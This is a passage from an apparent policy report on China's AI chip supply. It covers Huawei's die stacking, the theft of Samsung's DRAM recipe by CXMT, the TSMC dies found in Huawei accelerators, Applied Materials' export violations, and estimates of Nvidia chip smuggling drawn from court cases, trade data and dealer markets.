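As with the Kirin 9050 Pro, Huawei counts every layer's transistors but only one layer's area, whereas foundries usually quote the density of a single layer. By this method, Huawei plans to increase density from 238 million transistors per mm² in 2026 to 292 million in 2030 and 400 million in 2031.

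Ahmad and Wagner put the 2031 target at 295 million because they count the transistors in each layer by the standard method for comparing foundries. Their figure still adds the layers together, so a two-layer chip would need about 148 million in each, which is between their estimates for SMIC's N+4 and N+5. If SMIC can make N+5, it could therefore reach the target without EUV or a third layer.

Other companies can stack dies too. Counted the same way, AMD's MI450X accelerator, which places a 2 nm die on a 3 nm one, already has a theoretical density of 460 million. Nvidia's Feynman, due in 2028, will reportedly stack logic dies, which would give it over 500 million. The 2028 Ascend will still be unstacked, with about 137 million.

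### The supply of dies and memory

Neither method gives Huawei more good dies or memory stacks. An accelerator with two full layers of logic uses twice as much silicon as a flat one with the same footprint. Stacking's shorter wires may make each transistor more useful, but a 13% gain in clock speed wouldn't make up for a shortage of wafers. Liu Gang, a Chinese AI economist, said that innovative chip architecture "is not enough if manufacturing capacity cannot keep up" (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*).

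Huawei says its newest network design can connect up to a million accelerators. A million 960DTs would have about the same peak performance as a million H100s. That is roughly everything Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2028 if it has only Chinese HBM, so one cluster of that size would leave little or nothing for other customers.

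## Theft of trade secrets and evasion of the controls on chipmaking

China's chip industry has several ways of getting technology that foreign companies won't or can't sell it. Employees have copied their employers' secrets, Chinese firms have hired foreign specialists, and hackers have broken into company networks. Front companies have ordered chips from foreign foundries, and controlled tools have reached restricted fabs. Hiring specialists is usually lawful, and many accusations involving the other methods have never reached a court. Beijing denies sponsoring theft and says the United States abuses national security as a justification for its controls.

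### Samsung's memory recipe

The best-documented theft helped CXMT enter the memory business. In 2016 Samsung became the first company to sell DRAM made on an 18 nm process, which it had spent 1.6 trillion won ($1.2 billion) developing. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Blackmail, poaching and theft* reports that Samsung's recipe plan for the process lists some 600 manufacturing steps in order, with the machine, its maker and the operating conditions for each.

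CXMT, founded the same year, hired a former Samsung department head surnamed Kim to run development, and Kim recruited other Samsung engineers. They first tried to reconstruct an 18 nm process from memory. That wasn't enough, according to leaked court documents described in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*. Investigators found that a Samsung process engineer surnamed Park then copied the recipe by hand onto 12 pages of notes and took them out of the company. (Some earlier reports said a different engineer, Jeon, copied it.) Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung manager's apology for leaking tech to CXMT* reports that after Park joined CXMT, the company quickly put together its own 615-step recipe and barely changed the sequence afterwards.

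Investigators discovered the theft in 2022 through a separate case about deposition equipment. They searched a server and found a presentation titled "reference photos", which contained pictures of Samsung's recipe.

Kim received six years and four months in prison and a fine of 200 million won. Jeon, who managed CXMT's equipment purchases and earned about 2.9 billion won ($2.2 million) there over six years, denied the charges at first but admitted them on appeal. In October 2026 the Seoul High Court cut his sentence from seven years to five, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal*. Park is still at large. Other former Samsung employees are on trial, and most say they didn't know that anyone had stolen the recipe and that the engineers developed the process by pooling their own experience.

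Prosecutors also allege that CXMT got SK Hynix technology through a supplier, in exchange for large equipment orders, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Are Samsung, CXMT headed for an international legal showdown over chip secrets?*

The evidence against CXMT's management is weaker, because much of it comes from Jeon. He testified that the chief executive at the time, David Wang, demanded Samsung's recipes from the Korean staff and threatened to report them to the Korean government if they refused. Jeon also said that the Chinese government would not invest unless CXMT could reach 18 nm. Jeon had a reason to blame others, because the appeal court counted his testimony in a related case in his favour. CXMT did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment on Kim's sentence, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over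 China leak*. In 2019 the company said that it designed its first DDR4 chips entirely in-house.

### Hiring specialists

Engineers may generally take their skills and experience to a new employer, but not confidential documents or specific secrets, even memorised ones. In practice, experience and secrets are hard to separate. When Liang Mong-song joined SMIC, he inevitably brought his years of experience at TSMC and Samsung.

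CXMT offered Korean engineers at least twice their previous after-tax pay and hired some of them under the name of a fertiliser company it had set up. Using another company's name suggests CXMT expected objections, but it doesn't prove theft. A company might also do this to hide its hiring from competitors or get round non-compete agreements. A Taiwanese research institute says CXMT also recruited hundreds of engineers from Taiwan's memory firms through local intermediaries.

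Hired specialists can be more useful than documents because they can find faults that nobody wrote down. The EUV project in Shenzhen relies on former ASML staff for this reason. IO+'s *China’s all-or-nothing race for chip independence* (2025) estimates that reverse-engineering the machine without them would have taken decades.

### Google's AI systems, TSMC's 2 nm process and hacking

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's AI accelerators, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China and told potential investors that he could build such a supercomputer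 by copying and modifying Google's technology. According to the indictment, Google discovered the copying after learning that Ding had presented his company at an investor event in Beijing.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires the thief to know or intend that a foreign government will benefit. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence on that point, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand. Ding was sentenced to one day less than 12 months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* He is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

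A Chinese company with all of Google's chip designs would still need a foundry to make the chips, and TSMC makes Google's. Google's software might be more useful, since Huawei's clusters lose a lot of time to communication between chips, but Google wrote much of it for its own hardware.

Taiwan's case over TSMC's 2 nm process involved a Japanese toolmaker, Tokyo Electron, and isn't evidence of a transfer to China. In April 2026 a court convicted Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer who had moved to Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary, of unlawfully obtaining and using TSMC's technology. Three TSMC employees received two to six years in prison, and the ruling was open to appeal, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Focus Taiwan (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, Chen asked former colleagues for secrets about etching so that Tokyo Electron could sell TSMC more equipment. TSMC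 discovered the leak when its monitoring flagged unusual access to files.

Other cases do involve China but have little to do with AI. In *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*, Wang (2026) reports on an engineer who leaked camera-sensor technology while looking for work at Chinese companies, including Huawei's chip unit. The number of convictions is therefore a poor measure of how much China's AI chip programme has gained.

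Hacking cases rarely reach court, because investigators can seldom identify or arrest the attackers. In 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that Chimera, a hacking group that security researchers link to China, had spent more than two years inside the network of the Dutch chipmaker NXP. Investigators found the intrusion only because they traced a break-in at an airline back to it. NRC reported that the hackers took chip designs, while NXP said it had suffered no material damage. NXP mainly makes chips for cars, payment cards and industrial equipment, so the designs would be of little use for an AI accelerator. But a large chipmaker missed the intruders for two years, so there are probably other cases that nobody has discovered.

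### The TSMC dies in Huawei's accelerators

The largest known gain came from ordering finished chips. Since September 2020, TSMC has needed a licence to make advanced chips for Huawei. In October 2024, TechInsights opened Huawei's Ascend 910B, the predecessor of the 910C, and found a logic die made by TSMC. TechInsights told TSMC before publishing the result, and TSMC informed the US Commerce Department.

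A foundry has the layout of every chip it makes, so it can compare a suspicious die with its customers' orders. According to Reuters' sources at the time, the die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the Bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo.

Sophgo denied having any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. Huawei said it had not produced chips through TSMC since the 2020 restrictions took effect, and TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since then. Huawei's and TSMC's statements could both be literally true if an intermediary ordered the dies and passed them on to Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025, but that was an administrative decision, not a court finding.

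Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, wrote in March 2025 that government sources put the number of dies at more than two million. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, estimated nearly three million.

A 910C has two dies and about three-quarters of an H100's peak performance, so each die is worth about 0.375 H100-equivalents. If a fifth of the dies were lost in packaging, the supply would come to:

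- 2.0 million × 0.375 × 0.8 = 600,000 H100-equivalents
- 2.9 million × 0.375 × 0.8 = 870,000 H100-equivalents

The higher figure about equals Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire output in 2026. Even two million dies would take Chinese fabs more than three years to make at the rate JP Morgan estimated for 2025.

Washington reacted quickly, ordering TSMC in November 2024 to stop supplying advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. Two months later, BIS began presuming that advanced logic chips are controlled accelerators. Huawei's die would almost certainly exceed the 30 billion transistor limit for overcoming that presumption. Nvidia's A100, also made on a TSMC 7 nm process, has 54 billion transistors on 826 mm². At the same density, Huawei's 665 mm² die would have about 44 billion.

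In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways that designers it has not approved or authorised can overcome the presumption. According to Morrison Foerster, the options still open to a designer depend on where it is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A repeat of the Sophgo orders on the same scale now looks unlikely, at least at TSMC. The company also has a strong incentive to be careful, because it could face a penalty of $1 billion or more over those orders, as Reuters reported in April 2025.

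### Tools for SMIC

An ion implanter fires charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity, and a fab can't make transistors without one. Applied Materials, a leading American maker of these machines, admitted to 56 violations of the export rules involving sales to SMIC (BIS, *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, 2026).

BIS told Applied in September 2020 that it needed a licence to send SMIC such equipment, and put SMIC on the Entity List in December. The company applied for licences but also expanded a plant in South Korea. It partly built the machines in Massachusetts, shipped them with the remaining parts to Korea for further assembly and testing, and then sent them to SMIC. It delivered equipment for 54 implanters this way between March 2021 and June 2022. Two other charges concerned attempted shipments. The equipment was worth about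 $126 million in total.

Applied's trade department had concluded that the work in Korea "substantially transformed" the machines and made them foreign products. That test comes from customs law and doesn't exist in the export rules. BIS accepted that the company had misunderstood the law, but Applied also had a strong reason to prefer its interpretation, because losing SMIC's implanter orders would have cost it $112 million to $150 million a year. The day after BIS's letter arrived, a manager had told staff to go into "hyper drive" on Korea.

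Reuters first reported the investigation in 2023. Applied settled in February 2026 and agreed to pay $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the legal maximum, according to BIS (2026). It must also audit its export compliance twice, and BIS can suspend its export privileges for three years if Applied breaks the terms. Freifeld and Ward reported for Reuters that, according to the company, the Justice Department and the stock market regulator had closed their own inquiries.

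The shipments mainly saved SMIC time. Its managers had urged Applied to hurry because the implanters were the bottleneck in expanding a Beijing fab, but Applied believed that foreign competitors could quickly supply most of what it sold to SMIC. The order doesn't identify the chips that SMIC made with them, so it can't be used to estimate how many AI processors, if any, the machines made.

Applied could also keep selling to SMIC affiliates that BIS had not listed, which left another gap in the controls because SMIC can move wafers between neighbouring buildings. In 2024 SemiAnalysis alleged that an enclosed bridge connected a restricted SMIC fab in Shanghai to an unrestricted one, which would let the restricted fab use the other's tools. BIS would have to inspect the buildings or get internal records to find out how SMIC uses the bridge.

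Chip design tools have reached restricted buyers too. Cadence pleaded guilty in 2025 to selling design software and hardware to a Chinese military university through an alias, and agreed to pay more than $140 million.

### What stolen knowledge can deliver

A stolen recipe saves a chipmaker much of the search for a process that works. If engineers relying on memory got each of 615 steps right 99% of the time, only 0.2% of their chips would work. If the recipe raised the success rate at each step to 99.5%, about 5% would work. That is too few to sell, but enough for engineers to learn by comparing good chips with bad ones. To reach a yield of 54%, they would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time, which requires tuning their own machines for a long time.

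The recipe also made CXMT's investment safer. In 2018 the company committed 1.5 trillion won to buy all the equipment for its target capacity at once. Jeon testified that no company would do this without a recipe certain to succeed. A company developing its own process would normally test it on a small production line first, so the theft may have saved CXMT years of building as well as research.

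Even so, CXMT fell behind its plan. According to prosecutors, it had intended to start making 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018. It began selling DRAM in 2019, but Korea JoongAng Daily dates its first mass production of 10 nm-class memory, the category that includes 18 nm, to 2023, seven years after Samsung's. CXMT made its first annual profit only in 2025. It also had a lawful source of knowledge, a large archive of documents it acquired from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009.

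CXMT could use the recipe because foreign companies were still willing to sell it the machines. Production at Fujian Jinhua, another Chinese memory start-up, stalled after the US government put it on the Entity List in October 2018 and American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from its nearly finished fab. US prosecutors charged Jinhua and its Taiwanese partner, UMC, that year with stealing DRAM secrets from Micron. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid $60 million, while a judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024. Jinhua also lost UMC's help, so the comparison with CXMT isn't perfect, but it suggests that access to tools mattered at least as much as access to secrets.

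TSMC sued SMIC twice over stolen trade secrets. SMIC paid $175 million to settle the first case in 2005. In 2009, a California jury found SMIC liable in the second, and it agreed to pay another $200 million and hand over shares. SMIC still did not begin volume production at 28 nm until 2015, about four years after TSMC.

South Korean authorities say the Samsung leak also helped China develop high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Reuters. That is plausible, because CXMT had to learn to make DRAM before it could make HBM. But an 18 nm DRAM recipe doesn't cover how to stack the dies, and ten years after the theft CXMT's HBM3E yields were still only 20% to 30%. A copy of TSMC's 2 nm recipe would be even less useful to SMIC, because the process requires EUV machines that SMIC doesn't have.

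## How AI chips are smuggled into China, how many, and what limits the trade

Smuggled AI chips add to China's compute as soon as they are installed, without requiring a foundry or stolen know-how. Smugglers hide their activity, but it leaves traces in court files, customs records, market prices and loan documents.

### What the indictments have in common

Most of the American indictments describe a similar sequence. A company in a third country orders servers from an American manufacturer and declares that it will use them itself. After delivery, someone repackages or relabels the servers and sends them on to China. Until November 2026, most companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand could buy advanced accelerators without a US licence, so no official had to approve the first sale.

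A company buying chips for smugglers only has to look plausible on paper. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Tampa case in which the buyer was Janford Realtor, a property firm that prosecutors say had never completed a property deal. In a Houston case, prosecutors say warehouse workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, Sandkyan.

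Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out that selling the chips isn't illegal once they are in China, so dealers there advertise, which lets journalists find them.

The trade was small at first. In late 2023 a Chinese student carried six Nvidia cards from Singapore to China among personal belongings, as Shilov recounts in *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions*. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2023 that hundreds to low thousands of chips were smuggled into China each year. The bigger cases since then have involved whole servers, which usually hold eight accelerators each.

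### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, and two other men with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the three had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that Bloomberg identified the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok firm that was supposedly building AI infrastructure for Thailand.

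The $2.5 billion covers the servers the company bought, some of which may never have reached China. The indictment says that "most" of them did, but prosecutors give a firm figure only for a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers went there.

In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance staff visited the buyer and recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say that these were dummies without working parts and that the real machines had already left for China. They also say the conspirators prepared dummies for a Commerce Department inspection that December.

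One of the three, the broker Willy Sun, pleaded guilty on 12 November 2026 and must testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Steven Chang, who used to manage Super Micro's Taiwan office, remains at large. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but its alleged size has not been proved.

### Other prosecutions

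In August 2026 prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers containing Nvidia B300 chips. They called a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan, surnamed Zhang, the "central figure". This is the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports, according to a Financial Times report summarised in China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers reached China. With eight accelerators each, those servers would equal about 1,300 H100s, so the case matters more because of Zhang's position at Nvidia than because of the number of chips.

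In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a small computer company in California. According to NDTV Profit, prosecutors accuse him of sending servers worth over $300 million to China through Malaysia and Singapore and of giving manufacturers false documents about the servers' destination. The case has not gone to trial.

Several smaller cases follow the same pattern:

- Singapore charged three people with fraud in 2025 over servers worth $390 million. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) counts it among the suspected diversions to China.
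- The Houston case concerns at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to Savov, in *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips*. The owner of a Houston company has pleaded guilty. Epoch AI cites the plea deal as evidence that 1,776 H100s probably reached China.
- In the Tampa case, 400 older A100s reached China in two shipments, and the authorities stopped two more, according to the Justice Department statement in CBS News' *Justice Department charges 4 men in U.S*.

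### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that grew out of a Chinese games developer, became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia within about two years. Nobody has proved that it smuggled any of them.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. In June 2025 its agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side. These dates come from a joint statement by the two departments in mid-November 2026, which announced no charges, as Business Today notes. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related firms, including a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, to the Entity List, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. The listing isn't a court finding, and Alibaba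 calls its subsidiary's inclusion an error.

The main allegation is that Megaspeed sent accelerators on from Malaysia to China. It rests largely on a gap between two counts that Bloomberg reported. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia accelerators between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found servers holding the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Some of them may have been in transit or in storage. A US official who visited one of the company's Malaysian data centres in 2024 found Nvidia equipment still in boxes, according to a New York Times report cited in Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang*. The equipment could have been left in boxes for re-export or because the data centre wasn't ready.

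The New York Times also reported that a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had allowed the shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

There is better evidence that restricted chips reached Chinese companies linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Zhao, Wee and colleagues, in *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, examined filings that list servers pledged as loan collateral. They checked the serial numbers on the manufacturers' websites and identified nearly 400 servers with restricted chips, 28 of them with Blackwells. The filings don't show how the servers got to China or list Megaspeed as the supplier. Megaspeed says Huang left in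 August 2025.

Megaspeed denies breaking any law and has hired an American law firm to count its chips (MPR News, 2026). In December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that the company had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating (The Korea Times, 2026).

### Orders that don't match the electricity supply

A cloud company can't use more accelerators than it has power for, so outsiders can compare its orders with its data centres. Lui's case supplies a price for the calculation. In one order, Lui paid about $7.6 million for 27 servers with H100s. If each held eight, the Super Micro case works out as follows:

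- $7.6 million / (27 × 8) ≈ $35,000 per accelerator
- $2.5 billion / $35,000 ≈ 71,000 accelerators
- 71,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 100 MW

An H100 draws up to 0.7 kW, and the other half of the 1.4 kW allows for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the accelerators were B200s and estimates that there were 80,000 accelerators. These would need somewhat more electricity because B200s draw more than H100s.

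US officials say that OBON had far less than 100 MW of data-centre space, according to Engadget. Thailand's working AI data centres totalled a few hundred megawatts, so a start-up using 100 MW would have been one of the country's biggest operators. Nvidia replied that a young company's plans to expand in a friendly country shouldn't be treated as a warning sign. Nvidia has a point, since cloud companies often order chips before their buildings are finished. A mismatch between a buyer's order and its data-centre space is a good reason to ask questions before shipping, but it doesn't show where the chips went.

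In April 2026 Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended the company's contract and gave 68.4 MW of power capacity to another customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. That would power about 49,000 accelerators at 1.4 kW each. If Megaspeed was using all of it, investigators should be able to find out where the accelerators are now.

### From known cases to a total

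Epoch AI added up the chips in smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025 indictments and press investigations, and got about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost 90% of the compute comes from two cases, Super Micro with 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed with 111,000. The total would be much lower if either case turned out to be much smaller than alleged.

To get from known cases to all smuggling, Epoch AI discounts the allegations and then divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks has come to light. A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose three-quarters of the Super Micro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China, along with everything in the smaller cases. That makes about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which lowers the figure to 153,000. The result then depends on the detection rate:

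| Share of smuggling detected | Estimated total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's full simulation has a median of 530,000 and a similar range. Its central detection rate, 25%, is based on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips. Chip smuggling could be detected more often than tax evasion, because smugglers need large, expensive machines from a few manufacturers, and one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments.

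### Dealers and resale prices

The second method multiplies the number of dealers in the Chinese market by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI follows CNAS in assuming between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Dealers would sell 120,000 chips in total if there were 75 of them selling 1,600 each, which are values near the middle of these ranges on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips go through dealers, so the total number smuggled would be about 146,000.

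The range for sales per dealer is wide because it comes from a few interviews. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Dealers may exaggerate to attract customers, and two of them may offer the same server. CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but it called this data patchy and probably unreliable.

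The Financial Times found that dealers sold over $1 billion of restricted chips in about three months of 2025, after Washington temporarily banned the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. Epoch AI uses resale prices to convert this to about 24,000 chips, at roughly $42,000 each. The same period includes the $510 million in servers from the Super Micro case, so adding the two figures would probably count many chips twice.

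### Trade figures

Every legal shipment should appear in the records of both the exporting and the importing country. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion in server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, because exporters have a strong reason to hide smuggled servers from customs, while Chinese importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs.

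At $35,000 per chip, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 91,000 accelerators. But the two countries' figures often disagree for innocent reasons, because goods that pass through a free-trade zone or a third port may appear in only one country's statistics. Also, not all servers contain AI chips. Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling.

Searching individual shipment records for the names of restricted chips gives much smaller figures. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group in Washington, found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, together worth $13.4 million. That is about 0.4% of the gap in the Malaysian trade figures. Such a search misses relabelled goods, and C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade.

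### Tenders and building plans

Chinese buyers also publish documents that name the chips they want. C4ADS found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were part of larger contracts, which makes them easy to miss. Private companies don't have to publish tenders, so searching these documents mainly reveals purchases by public institutions.

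Bloomberg reported that operators in western China were building dozens of data centres that could house 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors. That figure reflects what the operators hoped to get. They may have overstated it to impress investors or local governments, or ended up using other chips. But according to Bloomberg's sources, US officials now believe that China has smuggled at least that many restricted processors.

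Security researchers occasionally find restricted chips that are already running. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that the Israeli firm Lava detected 32 B300s in the company's network but couldn't tell where they were physically located. This is fairly direct evidence, but researchers can get it only if the operator has left its monitoring software exposed to the internet.

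### How the published totals compare

| Source | What it counts | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | All smuggled chips | 2024 | 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) |
| ChinaTalk | All smuggled compute | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | All smuggled compute | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
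| Bloomberg | Chips that planned data centres could hold | Not a yearly figure | 115,000 chips |
| The Information | Chips imported by one network | Since 2023 | 240,000 chips |

The first three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method. Much of the difference between them comes from the mix of chips they assume. Epoch AI's 660,000 H100-equivalents are about 466,000 actual chips. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth more than two H100s, while ChinaTalk assumes a larger share of H100s.

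The Information's figure, $7.5 billion or more in imports by companies linked to Alice Huang, needs the most care. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion* breaks it down into $4.6 billion through Megaspeed, $2 billion through Speedmatrix and some purchases by a Chinese affiliate, so it seems to include everything Megaspeed imported into Southeast Asia. If the 86,000 accelerators Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites are still there, at most about 154,000 can have gone to China. Chinese companies could lawfully rent the ones that stayed, which is different from smuggling them.

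Even the reduced figure would be large for a single network. Adding half of the 80,000 chips in the Super Micro case gives about 194,000 chips from two networks, or 42% of Epoch AI's median count. If that share is right, either investigators and journalists have already found much of the trade or Epoch AI's median is too low. Jing Yang, who heads The Information's Asia bureau, leans towards the second explanation. She told NDTV Profit, in *Alice Huang Network's Nvidia Chip Imports May Be Just The Tip*, that the network may be only a fraction of the total.

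Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 is the most useful single figure if it is quoted with its range. It is about a third of Epoch AI's estimate of China's total compute, and similar to the compute Huawei got from the dies TSMC made for it. The estimate only runs to the end of 2025, and there is no comparable one for 2026. Yang says that American and Singaporean investigations have made smuggling considerably harder.

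### Whole racks and single servers

Six cards fit in a suitcase, but an Nvidia NVL72 rack weighs well over a tonne and needs liquid cooling and about 145 kW of power. A smuggler would need a buyer with a suitable building, specialists to install the rack and a convincing explanation for the order. Few companies outside the largest cloud providers buy such systems, so a missing one would be easier to notice.

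The known cases suggest that smugglers have mostly avoided this problem by choosing smaller machines. The B300 systems in the Taiwanese case, for example, are Nvidia servers with eight Blackwell chips each. Without the rack's fast links, each chip can exchange data at full speed with only seven others instead of 71.

This loss is tolerable for many uses. Zhao and colleagues note that H100s and H200s, which usually come in eight-chip servers, were the standard choice for training advanced models before Blackwell. A single B300 server has about 2,300 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with a trillion one-byte weights and the results it stores during conversations. Smuggled servers can therefore run very large models even if each is in a different city. Training a frontier model is harder because the buyer has to gather thousands of similar servers in one place.

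### Cost, delay and repairs

Smuggled chips cost more than lawful ones. One broker arranged the sale of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each, 43% more than Lui paid. Another sold servers for $103 million that had cost about $50 million. The 28 Blackwell servers in the loan filings cost nearly $15 million, or about $67,000 per chip if each server held eight.

A large company can afford the higher price. At $50,000 each, 50,000 H100s would cost $2.5 billion instead of $1.75 billion, and Tencent alone had planned to spend at least $4.2 billion on Nvidia products in 2027. The extra cost probably matters more to universities and start-ups.

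Unreliable delivery is a bigger problem for anyone planning a training run. In May 2023, three men began trying to order 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of Thai companies. By February 2024 the deal seemed to have collapsed. Nvidia and Super Micro had reported it to the authorities, according to The Daily Signal. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers worth $12 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport, Mint reports. A buyer counting on those servers would have lost about 240 accelerators and probably couldn't have sued to recover the money.

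This makes reliable suppliers valuable. Yang says that companies linked to Alice Huang gained access to DeepSeek's funding rounds this year by promising to find Nvidia chips on the black market. If that is correct, DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, was willing to sell equity partly to get a steadier supply of chips.

Owners of smuggled chips also can't expect Nvidia to repair them or honour the warranty. If 5% of the accelerators failed each year and the owner couldn't replace any, 86% would still work after three years (0.95³). The owner can also use parts from broken servers to repair others. Lack of support therefore does less harm than it first appears, though large training clusters are more sensitive to faults.

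Smuggled chips also gradually fall behind newer ones. CNAS estimated in 2023 that performance per dollar doubles roughly every two years for the best AI chips. On that trend, someone who paid twice the normal price for an H100 in 2024 got a quarter of the performance per dollar that a lawful buyer could get in 2026. A country relying on smuggled chips therefore has to keep smuggling new ones to stay near the frontier. But old chips remain useful while supply is short. Five-year-old A100 servers have tripled in price in China and can cost up to $82,000, according to Tom's Hardware.

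These difficulties have clearly not kept the trade small. In the Super Micro case, the $510 million of servers allegedly sent to China in a few weeks would have contained nearly 15,000 accelerators at H100 prices. Three or four such deliveries to one customer would be enough for a serious training cluster. Investigators have not shown that any customer received that many, and the servers in the loan filings were spread over several companies and provinces. The limits seem to affect who can use smuggled chips, and how well they can plan, more than how many chips arrive.

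### Enforcement

BIS has few people and little money to enforce the chip controls, and it also has to police chipmaking tools and exports to Russia. CNAS reported in 2025 that BIS's whole budget was $191 million and that the White House had asked Congress for $313 million. CNAS also estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported deals, more than twice what BIS spent on enforcing all export controls in a year.

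By mid-November 2026, the Justice Department had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The Commerce Department says penalties in export cases have risen 18-fold since the Biden administration. That figure is a poor guide to accelerator smuggling because large settlements, such as the $252 million from Applied Materials, concern other goods.

Enforcement also comes late. Liaw's indictment came about ten months after the busiest weeks of the alleged scheme. The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 but didn't put it on the Entity List until November 2026. Senators from both parties and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have criticised the delay. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argues that the listing will have little effect, because it lacks a special provision for foreign-made goods and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's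 chips in Taiwan. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, a separate rule already covers advanced accelerators wherever they are made.

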